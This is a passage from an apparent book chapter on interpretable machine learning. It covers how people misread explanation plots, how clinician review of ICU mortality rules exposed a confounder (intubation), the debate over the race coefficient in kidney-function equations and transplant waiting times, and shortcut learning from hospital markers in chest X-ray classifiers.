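The shuffled plots made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but did not significantly change how ready they thought it was for use or how many expressed suspicions about it. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model highly for readiness. One person who saw the real plots thought the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people, because they are more likely to inherit assets. Another, who saw shuffled plots, explained that a college education, a full-time private-sector job, marriage and white race indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense". All of these features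 can be connected with income, so people could easily think of a reason for whichever ones appeared at the top.

Many participants also misunderstood the plots. For each of the three plot types, no more than 5.6% could accurately explain what the score axis measured, and about half did not understand it at all. People who used the additive model answered factual questions about the plots more accurately than those who used SHAP, and were more sceptical of the model when the names were shuffled.

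In an exploratory analysis, participants with more experience of machine learning read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, though the correlations between experience and confidence in the model were weak. There were exceptions. One participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, pointing out that those people would get older, while another with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in shuffled plots.

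The study had no comparison group of labour economists or census experts, so it cannot show whether such experts would have done better. But most adults know enough about work and pay to wonder why 38-year-olds would earn so much more than people of 37 or 39. Many participants either did not use this knowledge or used it to defend the plot.

More recent studies mostly support these findings. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, a 2025 experiment, people who better understood a plot explaining a biased model saw more bias and trusted the model less. With a fair model, better understanding increased trust. But the researchers also raised trust in a biased model by making its bias less noticeable, without reducing the bias. They caution that just seeing gender among the features may have made some participants suspect bias.

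More information doesn't necessarily help. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) found that people trusted a discriminatory model more when they received more material presented as explanation, even though the longest explanation mostly repeated facts about the training data. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data protection law requires of explanations, experts found SHAP plots confusing, and some wanted more information about the individual features.

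*CoAX* (2026) also used the 1994 census data, along with data on wine and forests, to study how people interpret feature scores. The researchers chose these topics partly to limit the influence of prior knowledge. That makes people's reading of the scores easier to study, but the study can't show how much an expert's knowledge of the topic would add.

### Fifteen clinicians and 126 rules

In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) used that knowledge. They took 17 features from the records of 24,508 intensive-care patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008, and used them to predict which patients would die in hospital. Their method, RuleFit, builds many small decision trees, turns the branches into rules, and keeps the rules that contribute most to the prediction. The final model had 126 rules. A rule might select patients over 75 with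 systolic blood pressure below 80 and a low coma score.

Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco judged every rule, which took about 41 minutes on average. For each rule, they saw the typical values and ranges for the patients it selected, next to those for all patients. They rated the group's risk of death from 1 (much lower than the whole population's) to 5 (much higher), without seeing how many patients in the group had died.

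Death rates and ratings from 1 to 5 are on different scales, so the researchers compared them by rank:

1. They averaged the fifteen ratings for each rule and ranked the rules from lowest to highest perceived risk.
2. They calculated the death rate among the patients each rule selected and ranked the rules again, from lowest to highest.
3. They subtracted the clinicians' rank from the rank based on deaths.

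If a rule came 30th by deaths and 79th in the clinicians' ranking, for example, its difference would be −49. A negative number means that the clinicians thought the group was in more danger than the records suggested, and a positive number means the opposite. (One passage in the paper reverses the subtraction, but its list of disputed rules follows this order.) A weakness of the measure is that two groups with almost the same death rate can be many places apart if lots of other rules fall between them.

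The clinicians' ranking matched the records in most cases. When the researchers divided the rules into five groups by that ranking, average mortality rose from each group to the next. They then looked more closely at the twelve rules where the ranking and the records differed most, six in each direction.

### A coma score and a breathing tube

One of these rules selected patients with very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how well a patient responds to stimuli. Clinicians ranked this group 43 places higher for risk than it ranked in the records. A very low score normally means a patient is deeply unconscious and may well die. But staff cannot properly assess the responses of intubated patients, who are connected to a ventilator by a tube in the windpipe, and the database gave all of them the lowest possible score. The team that maintains the database confirmed this.

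Gennatas and colleagues then used a later version of the database to find out who had been intubated. Of the 1,236 patients with low scores who had not been intubated, 28% died, compared with 19% of the 6,493 intubated patients. The intubated group was about five times as large, so a low score in these records looked much less dangerous than real unresponsiveness. Three more of the disputed rules also included patients with the lowest scores, and the same coding error may have affected those rules.

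The clinicians also disagreed with two rules about the blood-oxygen ratio, which is the oxygen pressure in a patient's arteries divided by the proportion of oxygen in the air they breathe in. A high ratio usually means the lungs are working well, so the clinicians expected few deaths among patients with high ratios, but the records showed more.

The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers' data contained the average, 332.6, in its place. Kaur and colleagues had deliberately introduced the same kind of error when they changed people's ages to 38. Here the missing values were also related to treatment. About 6% of patients without a recorded ratio had a breathing tube, compared with about 60% of patients with a recorded ratio.

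The two disputed rules selected patients with ratios above about 337 and 342. Both cut-offs were slightly above 332.6, so the rules excluded everyone with a missing value and selected a group of mostly intubated patients. Above 337, the death rate was 13% for intubated patients and 4.6% for the others, or roughly 10% overall. The clinicians were right that healthy lungs are a good sign, but the model correctly predicted a higher death rate for this group than such lungs would suggest.

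Intubation was therefore a hidden confounder. It affected the recorded coma score and whether the data contained a real oxygen ratio, and it was linked to the risk of death. None of the 17 features recorded intubation directly, but in the later database the researchers could predict it from those features with 97% accuracy.

They also fitted one model to the patients' deaths and another to the clinicians' ratings, and the blood-oxygen ratio was the most important feature in both. The clinicians used the ratio as a measure of how well the lungs worked, while the model of deaths used it largely as a proxy for intubation. Anyone who compared only the two lists of important features would have missed this difference and thought that the clinicians and the model agreed.

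The researchers used the clinicians' ratings to decide where to look for these errors, then checked the records and contacted the database team. The clinicians gave their opinions before seeing any results, so they could not invent a reason for a surprising death rate. The data scientists in the other study saw the plots first. Because the two studies differed in procedure as well as in participants, they do not show how much of the clinicians' success came from medical knowledge.

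### When the clinicians were wrong

Gennatas and colleagues blame the clinicians for at least six of the twelve largest disagreements. In two cases, the clinicians overestimated the danger for patients around 80 or older whose other measurements were fairly good. In four others, they underestimated the danger of high blood urea or bilirubin, although earlier research had linked both to higher mortality.

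The case about old age is less certain than the other four. Doctors may send only the healthier people over 80 to intensive care, which would make old age look safer in the records than it is. As with asthma, the right answer would depend on what the prediction was for.

The researchers then removed the disputed rules from the model, starting with the largest disagreements. This made predictions worse for other patients from the original database, because those records contained the same errors as the training data. But it improved predictions on a rebuilt version of the database, where many of the same patients' values had changed, and on new patients treated between 2008 and 2012. Removing too many rules made these predictions less accurate. With only the less disputed rules, the model needed about 400 training patients to reach its best performance on the rebuilt data, compared with about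 800 when it used all the rules.

All of these patients came from one hospital, so the results do not show that the method would work elsewhere. The method also removes rules without determining whether the clinicians judged them correctly, so it could remove a rule about urea that they had misjudged as well as a rule that depended on a coding error.

In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) tried the method in two intensive-care units for children. Their model predicted whether doctors would successfully remove a child's breathing tube, and 25 doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists judged its 46 rules. The researchers divided each rank difference by the standard deviation of the experts' answers, so a given difference counted for more when the experts agreed with each other.

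Removing the three most disputed rules raised the AUC in the second unit from 0.791 to 0.799. Digitale and colleagues say such a small improvement is unlikely to matter to patients. They found no major errors in the data, so the experts may have had less to correct than in Boston.

Most of the gain came from removing one rule, about children who had been intubated for only 12 hours and were slightly less sedated than average. On a scale from 1 (least likely to have the tube removed successfully) to 46 (most likely), the model ranked this group 1st, because none of these cases in the training data had succeeded. The experts ranked it 43rd. With a standard deviation of 0.65, the adjusted difference was (1 − 43) / 0.65, or about −65. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the experts misread "12 hours" as meaning that a doctor already considered the child ready. But 20% and 40% of such cases succeeded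 in the two test sets, so the training data clearly understated the chance of success, though the experts may have overstated it.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, used expert review to build a warning system for intensive care in Guangzhou, China. Experts helped reduce 389 rules to 180. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of emergencies caught, rose from 0.52 to 0.56 in the same hospital. On American patients, the final system scored 0.53, against 0.48 for the best version of the original model. That comparison doesn't isolate the experts' contribution, because an automatic method had removed thousands of rules before they saw any. The final system also missed more than half of the emergencies, possibly because the experts preferred cautious rules.

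### Builders, breakers and consumers

In companies, people who know the model often have to work with people who know the subject. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, in fields such as banking, healthcare and transport. They describe three roles, and one person may have several. Model builders design and test a model, model breakers look for faults in it, and model consumers use its results. The breakers include domain experts, product managers and legal auditors.

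This cooperation often begins before there is a model. One interviewee in finance asked clients what they thought drove the outcome, then went through the available variables with them. Some builders in regulated industries worked with auditors to write a document explaining what each feature meant and why using it would not break the law. A healthcare data scientist found that discussions with experts after a model was trained sometimes revealed features that were "not properly coded" and sometimes led to an unexpected discovery.

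Builders did not always accept what the experts told them. One consultant talked about a client's "superstition", a belief about the data that might turn out to be folk wisdom. Another interviewee turned such beliefs into constraints on the model, such as a rule that a higher exam score must never hurt an applicant. If a constraint made the model much less accurate, she wanted to know why, but she lacked good tools for finding out.

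A doctor described a precaution similar to the one in the Boston study. In the projects he knew, a person always made a judgement before the computer gave its recommendation, so that the recommendation could not influence the judgement. But Hong and colleagues interviewed mostly data scientists, so their account of how experts and users think comes largely from the people who build models for them.

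### When two explanations disagree

Some of Hong and colleagues' interviewees also distrusted the explanation tools. One complained that LIME, a method that fits a simple formula to a model's predictions around one case, gave very different results each time he ran it. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that different methods also commonly disagree with each other. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

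Such a contradiction can appear even when both methods work correctly. The invented bank model in the first section adds 0.4 to the log-odds of default for each year's income that an applicant owes. Suppose the average applicant owes one year's income and a particular applicant owes half that. A gradient method, which measures the effect of a small increase in a feature, gives debt a score of +0.4, because more debt would raise the risk. SHAP instead compares the applicant with the average and gives 0.4 × (0.5 − 1), or −0.2, because this applicant's debt is below average.

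Krishna and colleagues developed six measures of disagreement. The simplest is the overlap between two lists of the most important features, so two top-five lists with three features in common score 0.6. Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same position or the same sign. They compared six explanation methods on several types of model and data. In a model that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same position to fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words. The methods generally agreed more on tables with few features.

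They then showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for a model trained on data from COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. When participants thought two explanations disagreed, they could choose one or say that it depended. They chose a version of SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that included it, and a method called Gradient × Input in only 7%. In about a third of cases they cited the method's theory or publication date, and in another third they said one explanation matched their intuition. Others said SHAP and LIME were better for data in tables.

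Fourteen participants had seen such disagreements in their own work. Half of them relied on personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, and five had no way to decide. Only two suggested measuring how faithfully each explanation matched the model.

Choosing between explanations by intuition is risky, because people may reject an accurate one that would have told them something new. One participant noticed that Gradient × Input gave weight only to age and race, and suggested that the data might be biased. Possible bias could be a reason to investigate the model further, but it does not show that the explanation is wrong.

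## The race coefficient in estimates of kidney function

The clinicians who reviewed the intensive-care rules helped uncover errors in the data, but experts can also give a feature a poorly supported meaning and keep it for decades. Until 2021, American laboratories typically reported two estimates of a patient's kidney function, a higher one for Black patients and a lower one for everyone else. The formulas produced the higher estimate by multiplying the lower one by a fixed number, which many doctors believed corrected for greater muscle mass.

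The formulas estimate the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Levey, Coresh and colleagues (2006), in *Using Standardized Serum Creatinine Values*, give a normal rate of about 120 to 130 millilitres per minute for healthy young adults, adjusted to a standard body surface area of 1.73 square metres. The rate falls by about 1 millilitre per minute each year after age 40. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease when the rate stays below 60 for three months, or when there are other lasting signs of kidney damage.

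To measure the rate directly, staff give the patient a tracer and track how quickly it passes into the urine. This is impractical in everyday care, so laboratories estimate the rate from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove from the blood. Creatinine levels rise when the kidneys filter more slowly, but they are also higher in people whose bodies produce more creatinine. Two people with the same level can therefore have different filtration rates.

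### How 197 patients led to a multiplier

The first widely used formula of this kind came from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study, a clinical trial of low-protein diets and strict blood pressure control in people with kidney disease. The researchers had a creatinine level and a directly measured filtration rate for 1,628 patients, 197 (12%) of them Black. In *A more accurate method to estimate glomerular filtration rate from serum creatinine* (1999), they used stepwise regression, which adds or removes predictors one at a time depending on how much each improves the fit. They trained the formula on 1,070 randomly chosen patients and tested it on the other 558. The six predictors that remained were creatinine, age, sex, race, and the levels of urea nitrogen and albumin in the blood.

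The regression used logarithms, so each weight becomes a multiplier or a power on the original scale. The six-predictor formula multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.18. A simpler version followed in 2000, without urea nitrogen and albumin, and its multiplier was about 1.21. The weight for race therefore depended partly on which other features were in the formula. Levey and colleagues give the simpler version as revised in 2006 for standardised creatinine tests:

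eGFR = 175 × creatinine^−1.154 × age^−0.203 × 0.742 (if female) × 1.212 (if Black)

Here eGFR is the estimated filtration rate, and creatinine is in milligrams per decilitre. On the logarithmic scale, the weight for race is ln 1.212, or about 0.19.

Race was a single column with two values. Levey and colleagues acknowledge that study staff filled it in "without explicit criteria, probably by examination of skin color". The column therefore recorded a staff member's impression of a patient's appearance. Laboratories later applied the resulting weight to millions of people whose race they had learned in other ways.

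In 2009 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) produced a more accurate formula from ten studies with 8,254 participants, 2,601 of them Black. Its race multiplier was 1.159. The American Society of Nephrology notes that researchers had validated the MDRD formula in another study with 1,703 African American participants. A small sample alone therefore cannot explain the difference the MDRD researchers found.

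### The muscle-mass explanation

The 1999 paper gave this reason for the difference: "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons" (quoted in Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026, *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*). If this were true, Black patients would produce more creatinine on average, and a formula without a correction would underestimate how well their kidneys filter it.

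Muscle affects the estimates for individuals. In *How unmeasured muscle mass affects estimated GFR and diagnostic inaccuracy*, researchers scanned transplant recipients and compared their estimated and measured filtration rates. Each additional 10 kilograms of muscle lowered the estimate by about 6 millilitres per minute relative to the measured rate, while body fat made no difference.

But the MDRD formula contained no measurement of muscle, so greater muscle mass, like Tom Swift's "compactness", was a plausible name for a number the analysis had produced. The claim that Black people have more muscle came from three earlier studies. According to the Academy of Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine, these covered only 176 Black children and adults in total and were "only tangentially related to lean body mass". In a talk covered in AJMC's *Flawed racial assumptions in eGFR have care implications*,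 the kidney specialist Nwamaka Eneanya called the studies small, flawed and of poor quality, and said that later versions of the formula kept the assumption.

Researchers can test the explanation in dialysis patients. Their kidneys remove little or no creatinine, so differences in their blood creatinine should come mainly from how much they produce. *Higher serum creatinine concentrations in black patients with chronic kidney disease* (Hsu, Johansen and colleagues, 2008) compared Black dialysis patients with others after adjusting for body size and nutrition. Creatinine was higher in the Black patients, and nutrition and body composition did not fully explain the difference.

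*The Metabolism of Creatinine and Its Usefulness to Evaluate Kidney Function* describes a comparison of creatinine levels in Black, Asian, Hispanic and white dialysis patients. Levels were about 1.7 milligrams per decilitre higher in Black patients than in white patients, and about 1.6 higher in Asian patients than in white patients. The differences remained after adjustment for the amount of water inside the body's cells, a proxy for muscle mass. Yet the kidney formulas had no multiplier for Asian patients, who were grouped with white patients as "non-Black".

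Something other than muscle mass may therefore raise creatinine. One candidate is the GATM gene, which helps the body make creatine, the substance that muscle turns into creatinine. *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene* links higher creatinine levels to versions of the gene that are more common in people of African ancestry.

Some critics objected, for moral as well as scientific reasons, to the explanation that Black people are more muscular. Undark's *Can an Equation to Help Determine Kidney Health Be Racist?* describes a meeting at the University of California, Davis, where a speaker traced this belief to slavery. Arjun Manrai of Harvard Medical School says the evidence does not support the hypothesis, which can reinforce racial stereotypes.

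Karen Titus reports in CAP Today that a student asked a teacher named Hoenig why a formula would assign better kidney function to the people at the greatest risk of kidney failure. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* puts the rate of kidney failure among Black Americans at about three times the rate among white Americans. This higher risk is compatible with the multiplier, because a group can have more kidney disease and also have higher creatinine at any given filtration rate. But the question led Hoenig to review the studies with her students, and they found no compelling reason to keep the multiplier.

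### The case for keeping the multiplier

The multiplier could make the estimates more accurate even if the muscle explanation is wrong. *Kidney Disease, Race, and GFR Estimation* (Levey, Titan and colleagues, 2020) defends the multiplier mainly on these grounds. In the data behind the 2009 formula, Black participants had a measured filtration rate 16% higher, on average, than other participants with the same age, sex and creatinine. Levey and colleagues admit that the reasons are "only partly understood", but a formula that ignores the difference will tend to give Black patients estimates that are too low.

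They also point out that every formula based on creatinine uses stand-ins for muscle mass, such as age, sex, height or weight. A coefficient for sex is only right on average too, since some women are more muscular than some men.

Estimates of kidney function that are too low can harm patients. Doctors use the estimates to decide when to stop the diabetes drug metformin, whether to start certain newer drugs, whether to avoid scans that need a contrast agent, and when to begin dialysis. Without the multiplier, some Black patients might lose a drug they could safely take or be wrongly diagnosed with kidney disease. Levey and colleagues proposed keeping the race term for now, telling patients about it, making allowances for those who preferred not to state their race, and confirming important results with other tests. They would have preferred an equally good formula without race, had one existed.

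This argument is strong for averages in the populations the researchers studied, but weaker outside them. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* describes the value of the race adjustment outside the United States as unclear. A British study, *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity*, warns that an inappropriate adjustment could reduce Black patients' access to care. Nobody can tell from the average how well the multiplier suits a particular person, such as someone with one Black parent.

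### Looking for a substitute for race

A better test is to measure filtration, body composition and ancestry in the same people, as Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) did in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*. They studied 1,248 American adults with chronic kidney disease, 458 of whom identified as Black. Among participants of the same age, sex and measured filtration rate, creatinine was 10.7% higher in those who identified as Black.

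The researchers first fitted a formula with creatinine, age, sex and race. The race term raised the estimate by 12.8%. They then added measurements that might explain it. Black participants had more fat-free mass on average, 62.3 kilograms compared with 58.6, but including this reduced the race term only to 12.4%. Phase angle, measured by passing a weak electric current through the body, reduced it to 10.5%, and the amount of creatinine in a day's urine reduced it to 10.7%. The best combination of measurements left 8.7%.

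About two thirds of the race term therefore remained unexplained. Some of it could still reflect muscle, since electrical measurements of the body are only approximate. Diet seemed unlikely to explain the rest, because Black participants reported eating less protein. The kidneys' active secretion of creatinine did not differ by race. The body can also lose creatinine through the gut, but the researchers did not measure this. The British study cites an earlier analysis of the same American cohort that found a very different result: body-composition measurements reduced the adjustment from 20% to 3.3%. The role of muscle is therefore less settled than defenders and critics of that explanation have sometimes suggested.

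Hsu and colleagues next replaced race with each participant's percentage of African ancestry, estimated from genetic markers. They also tried a different blood marker, cystatin C, a protein the kidneys filter. They developed the formulas on 844 participants and tested them on the other 404. The table gives the results for Black participants.

| Features in the formula | Median underestimate of the filtration rate | Estimates within 10% of the measured rate |
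|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, age, sex | 3.99 | 31% |
| Creatinine, age, sex, race | 1.11 | 42% |
| Creatinine, age, sex, African ancestry | 1.33 | 42% |
| Cystatin C, age, sex | 0.33 | 41% |

Ancestry worked as well as race in the estimates, but this doesn't show that the cause is genetic, because the two features carried almost the same information. The median share of African ancestry was 82.6% among participants who identified as Black and 0.2% among the others. Anything that differed between the two groups, including income, stress or medical care, would therefore correlate with ancestry almost as closely as with race. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that socioeconomic or other factors related to race could account for the association.

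The race term is hard to read as biology mainly because race in these data is a social classification, made by participants themselves or by clinic staff. It can predict creatinine through genes, living conditions or both, and the weight would look the same in each case. The weight of 12.8% describes creatinine and filtration in this sample. It cannot alone support the claim that Black people have more muscle or that they have different kidneys.

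Adding race or ancestry to the formula based on cystatin C did not improve it, and Black participants' cystatin C levels differed from those of other participants by only 0.03% after adjustment for age, sex and filtration rate. Hsu and colleagues concluded that doctors should not simply delete race from the creatinine formulas, because this would make the estimates worse for Black patients, but could avoid using race by switching to cystatin C. They add that the test's cost and standardisation would need attention first. Their participants were all research volunteers with kidney disease, so the results may not hold for people with healthier kidneys.

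### The race-free equation of 2021

Some hospitals had already stopped using the multiplier and were calculating Black patients' estimates with the 2009 formula in the same way as everyone else's. In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the question, and in 2021 it recommended a new race-free formula. The CKD-EPI group had made this formula by removing the race column from the old data and refitting all the other weights.

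The group tested the options on 4,050 people from other studies, 579 of them Black. In the table below, a plus sign means the typical estimate was too high and a minus sign means it was too low.

| Formula | Median error, Black participants | Median error, others | Within 30% of the measured rate (Black participants / others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 | 85.1% / 89.5% |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 | 86.4% / 89.5% |
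| 2021, creatinine | −3.6 | +3.9 | 87.2% / 86.5% |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | −0.1 | +2.9 | 90.5% / 90.8% |

The 2009 formula overestimated kidney function in these Black participants, so the multiplier of 1.159 was too large for them. Removing the multiplier made the formula underestimate their kidney function by a larger amount. By rough interpolation, a multiplier of about 1.11 would have given both groups the same error.

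The new creatinine formula left the gap between the groups at about 7.6, the same as after deleting the multiplier. Refitting divided the error between the groups, because a single formula fitted to both falls somewhere between them, at a point that depends on how many people each group contributes. When the researchers changed the proportion of Black participants in the training data, each group's error changed but the gap did not. The 2021 formula would therefore underestimate Black patients' kidney function more if the original studies had recruited fewer Black participants.

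These shifts move many people across the diagnostic threshold for kidney disease. The CKD-EPI group projected that the number of Black American adults with the disease would rise from 4.56 million to 5.18 million, while the number among non-Black adults would fall from 25.17 million to 22.02 million. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, cites a larger projection in which 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose a diagnosis. Williams objects that the old formula already led to the same treatment for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured filtration rate. Earlier diagnosis may help some Black patients get treatment but expose others to unnecessary treatment. Some non-Black patients may lose care they need or receive drugs that are unsafe for weak kidneys.

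The version with both blood markers reduces these drawbacks. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* likewise describes accurate race-free estimates as hard to achieve in practice and cystatin C as a promising way to get them.

### An estimate of 18 and a threshold of 20

The multiplier mattered most for people who needed a transplant. American patients with advanced kidney disease can start building up waiting time once their filtration rate falls to 20, even before they need dialysis. Candidates who have waited longer get higher priority for a kidney.

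For a hypothetical 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.68, the 2009 formula gives an estimate of 18.0 if his record does not list him as Black, so he qualifies. If his record does list him as Black, the formula multiplies 18.0 by 1.159 and gives 20.9, so he has to wait. The older multiplier of 1.212 would raise the 18.0 to 21.8. The 2021 formula gives him 19.2 whatever his race, and he qualifies.

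A Black patient's estimate before multiplication had to fall to 17.3 with the 2009 multiplier, or 16.5 with the older one, before the final figure reached 20. If the estimate before multiplication drops by 2 a year, the multipliers delay reaching 20 by about 16 and 21 months respectively.

Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, followed 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and found that their estimates reached the threshold sooner without the race term. I.M. Matters (2020), a publication for American internists, describes a study of one health system in which 64 African American patients had estimates of 20 or less only after researchers removed the multiplier. None of the 64 had been referred, evaluated or listed for a transplant, compared with 30 (19.2%) of the 156 African American patients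 who were below the threshold even with the multiplier. Those 156 had weaker kidneys, so doctors would probably have referred more of them in any case, but the absence of any referrals among the 64 is consistent with doctors following the reported number.

It is harder to establish whether the multiplier gave these patients a falsely high estimate. UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* states that race-inclusive formulas overestimated Black candidates' kidney function. The CKD-EPI group's test data show a median overestimate of 3.7, but the same formula was further off without the multiplier. A Black patient certainly needed a higher creatinine level to qualify than a non-Black patient of the same age and sex. As with asthma in the pneumonia data, the harm from an error depends on how the prediction is used. An underestimate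 can prevent a patient from getting a drug, but near the transplant threshold it gives the patient an earlier place in the queue, while an overestimate gives them a later one.

### Giving back waiting time

From July 27, 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for American transplants, banned estimates of kidney function that included race. The ban did not help Black patients who had already joined the list late because of earlier estimates. A second rule, effective January 5, 2023, gave every kidney transplant programme a year to meet a requirement to search for these patients and apply to backdate their waiting time.

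Khazanchi, Fleishman and colleagues examined the effect on 181,314 candidates, 56,344 of them Black. According to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026), 21,119 candidates received corrections, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The gains totalled 51,061 years, a mean of about 2.4 years per corrected candidate. The mean is higher than the median because a few candidates gained much more, including one who gained 21.2 years.

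The researchers compared transplant rates before and after the policy, allowing for existing trends. Among Black candidates, the policy coincided with an increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0), followed by a slow decline. Other candidates' rates did not change significantly when the policy began and declined similarly afterwards. This makes a general change in the transplant system a less likely explanation for the increase, but it can't rule out other measures that helped Black candidates at the same time. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* adds that transplant centres differed in how consistently they made the corrections.

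Obayemi and colleagues show that the correction could miss people it was meant to help. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, 274 Black candidates were potentially eligible, but only 109 got waiting time back. Another 104 did not because the hospital could not find the necessary laboratory results. The remaining 61 had already left the list, died or received a transplant.

Staff needed an old result to make a correction, and it had to show that the patient would have qualified earlier without the race term. Patients often had blood tests in emergency departments, local clinics or private laboratories whose records the transplant centre could not see. Some learned they had kidney disease only when they needed emergency dialysis, so there may have been no earlier test to find. Obayemi and colleagues recommend that centres help patients trace old results. The 109 successful candidates gained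 298 years between them, and 27 had received a kidney by July 2024.

### Race in the donor index

Race also affected how doctors valued donated kidneys. The Kidney Donor Profile Index ranks kidneys from deceased donors by their expected risk of failing, from 0% for the lowest risk to 100% for the highest. Until October 31, 2024, a kidney from a Black donor received a higher score than an otherwise identical kidney from a donor who was not Black. The transplant network then removed donor race and hepatitis C from the calculation. Its Minority Affairs Committee argued that race was a poor proxy for genetic variation.

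*Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) compared the year before the change with the year after it. Kidneys from Black donors rose from 6.9% to 16.9% of those in the best category (scores up to 20%) and fell from 22.9% to 12.4% of those in the worst (scores above 85%). Surgeons transplanted 71.5% of Black donors' kidneys in the year after the change, up from 66.9%, and 72.1% of other kidneys, up from 70.1%.

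Within most categories, however, surgeons became less likely to use a Black donor's kidney. In the large middle category, with scores from 35% to 85%, use fell from 78.9% to 72.6%. He and colleagues suggest that some transplant centres may still treat donor race as a sign of lower quality. Part of the drop would have happened anyway, because kidneys with more medical problems moved into this category when their race penalty disappeared. But that does not easily explain why surgeons now used a smaller share of Black donors' kidneys than of other donors' kidneys in the same category (72.6% compared with 76.6%). Before the change they had used a larger share (78.9% compared with 73.1%), which suggests that they were already disregarding some of the old penalty.

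## Hospital marks and race in chest X-ray classifiers

The kidney formulas included race as a variable, so critics could see its weight and ask laboratories to remove it. Neural networks that read chest X-rays take in only the brightness values of tens of thousands of pixels, none of which means anything on its own. The features they learn from these pixels may respond to signs of disease, but also to the scanner, the hospital or the patient's race. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network predicts a disease from something that merely tends to accompany it in the training data.

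### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They used images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both to train networks to detect pneumonia, then tested the networks on images they had held back. The table gives the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 if a network ranks every X-ray with pneumonia above every X-ray without it.

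| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Networks trained on images from either NIH or Mount Sinai did worse at the other hospital. Oddly, the network trained on both (last row) scored 0.733 at NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai, but 0.931 when the researchers pooled the same test images.

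Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). In the pooled data, about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH. AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without, so most of these pairs came from different hospitals. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, using no information about the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861.

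Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified more than 99.9% of the images from both. It relied strongly on a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the marker would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of an NIH image's 49 regions were each enough for the network to recognise it with at least 95% certainty.

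A network could even identify whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department, and it did so without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had reversed colours, with air appearing white. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

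To test whether networks exploited such differences, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When they selected patients so that the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern was the same when NIH had the higher rate.

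Interpreting the "Mount Sinai" mark requires some knowledge of the hospitals. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The Mount Sinai labels also used a looser standard than those of the other two hospitals, counting an image as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The hospital mark therefore carried information about how sick the patients were and what the researchers had counted as pneumonia.

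Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. A network that learned to look for tubes as a shortcut might do well in tests at any hospital, but in an emergency department it could miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they haven't been treated and have no tube yet. Like asthma in the pneumonia records, the tube would partly reflect treatment.

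### COVID-19 and the letters in the corner

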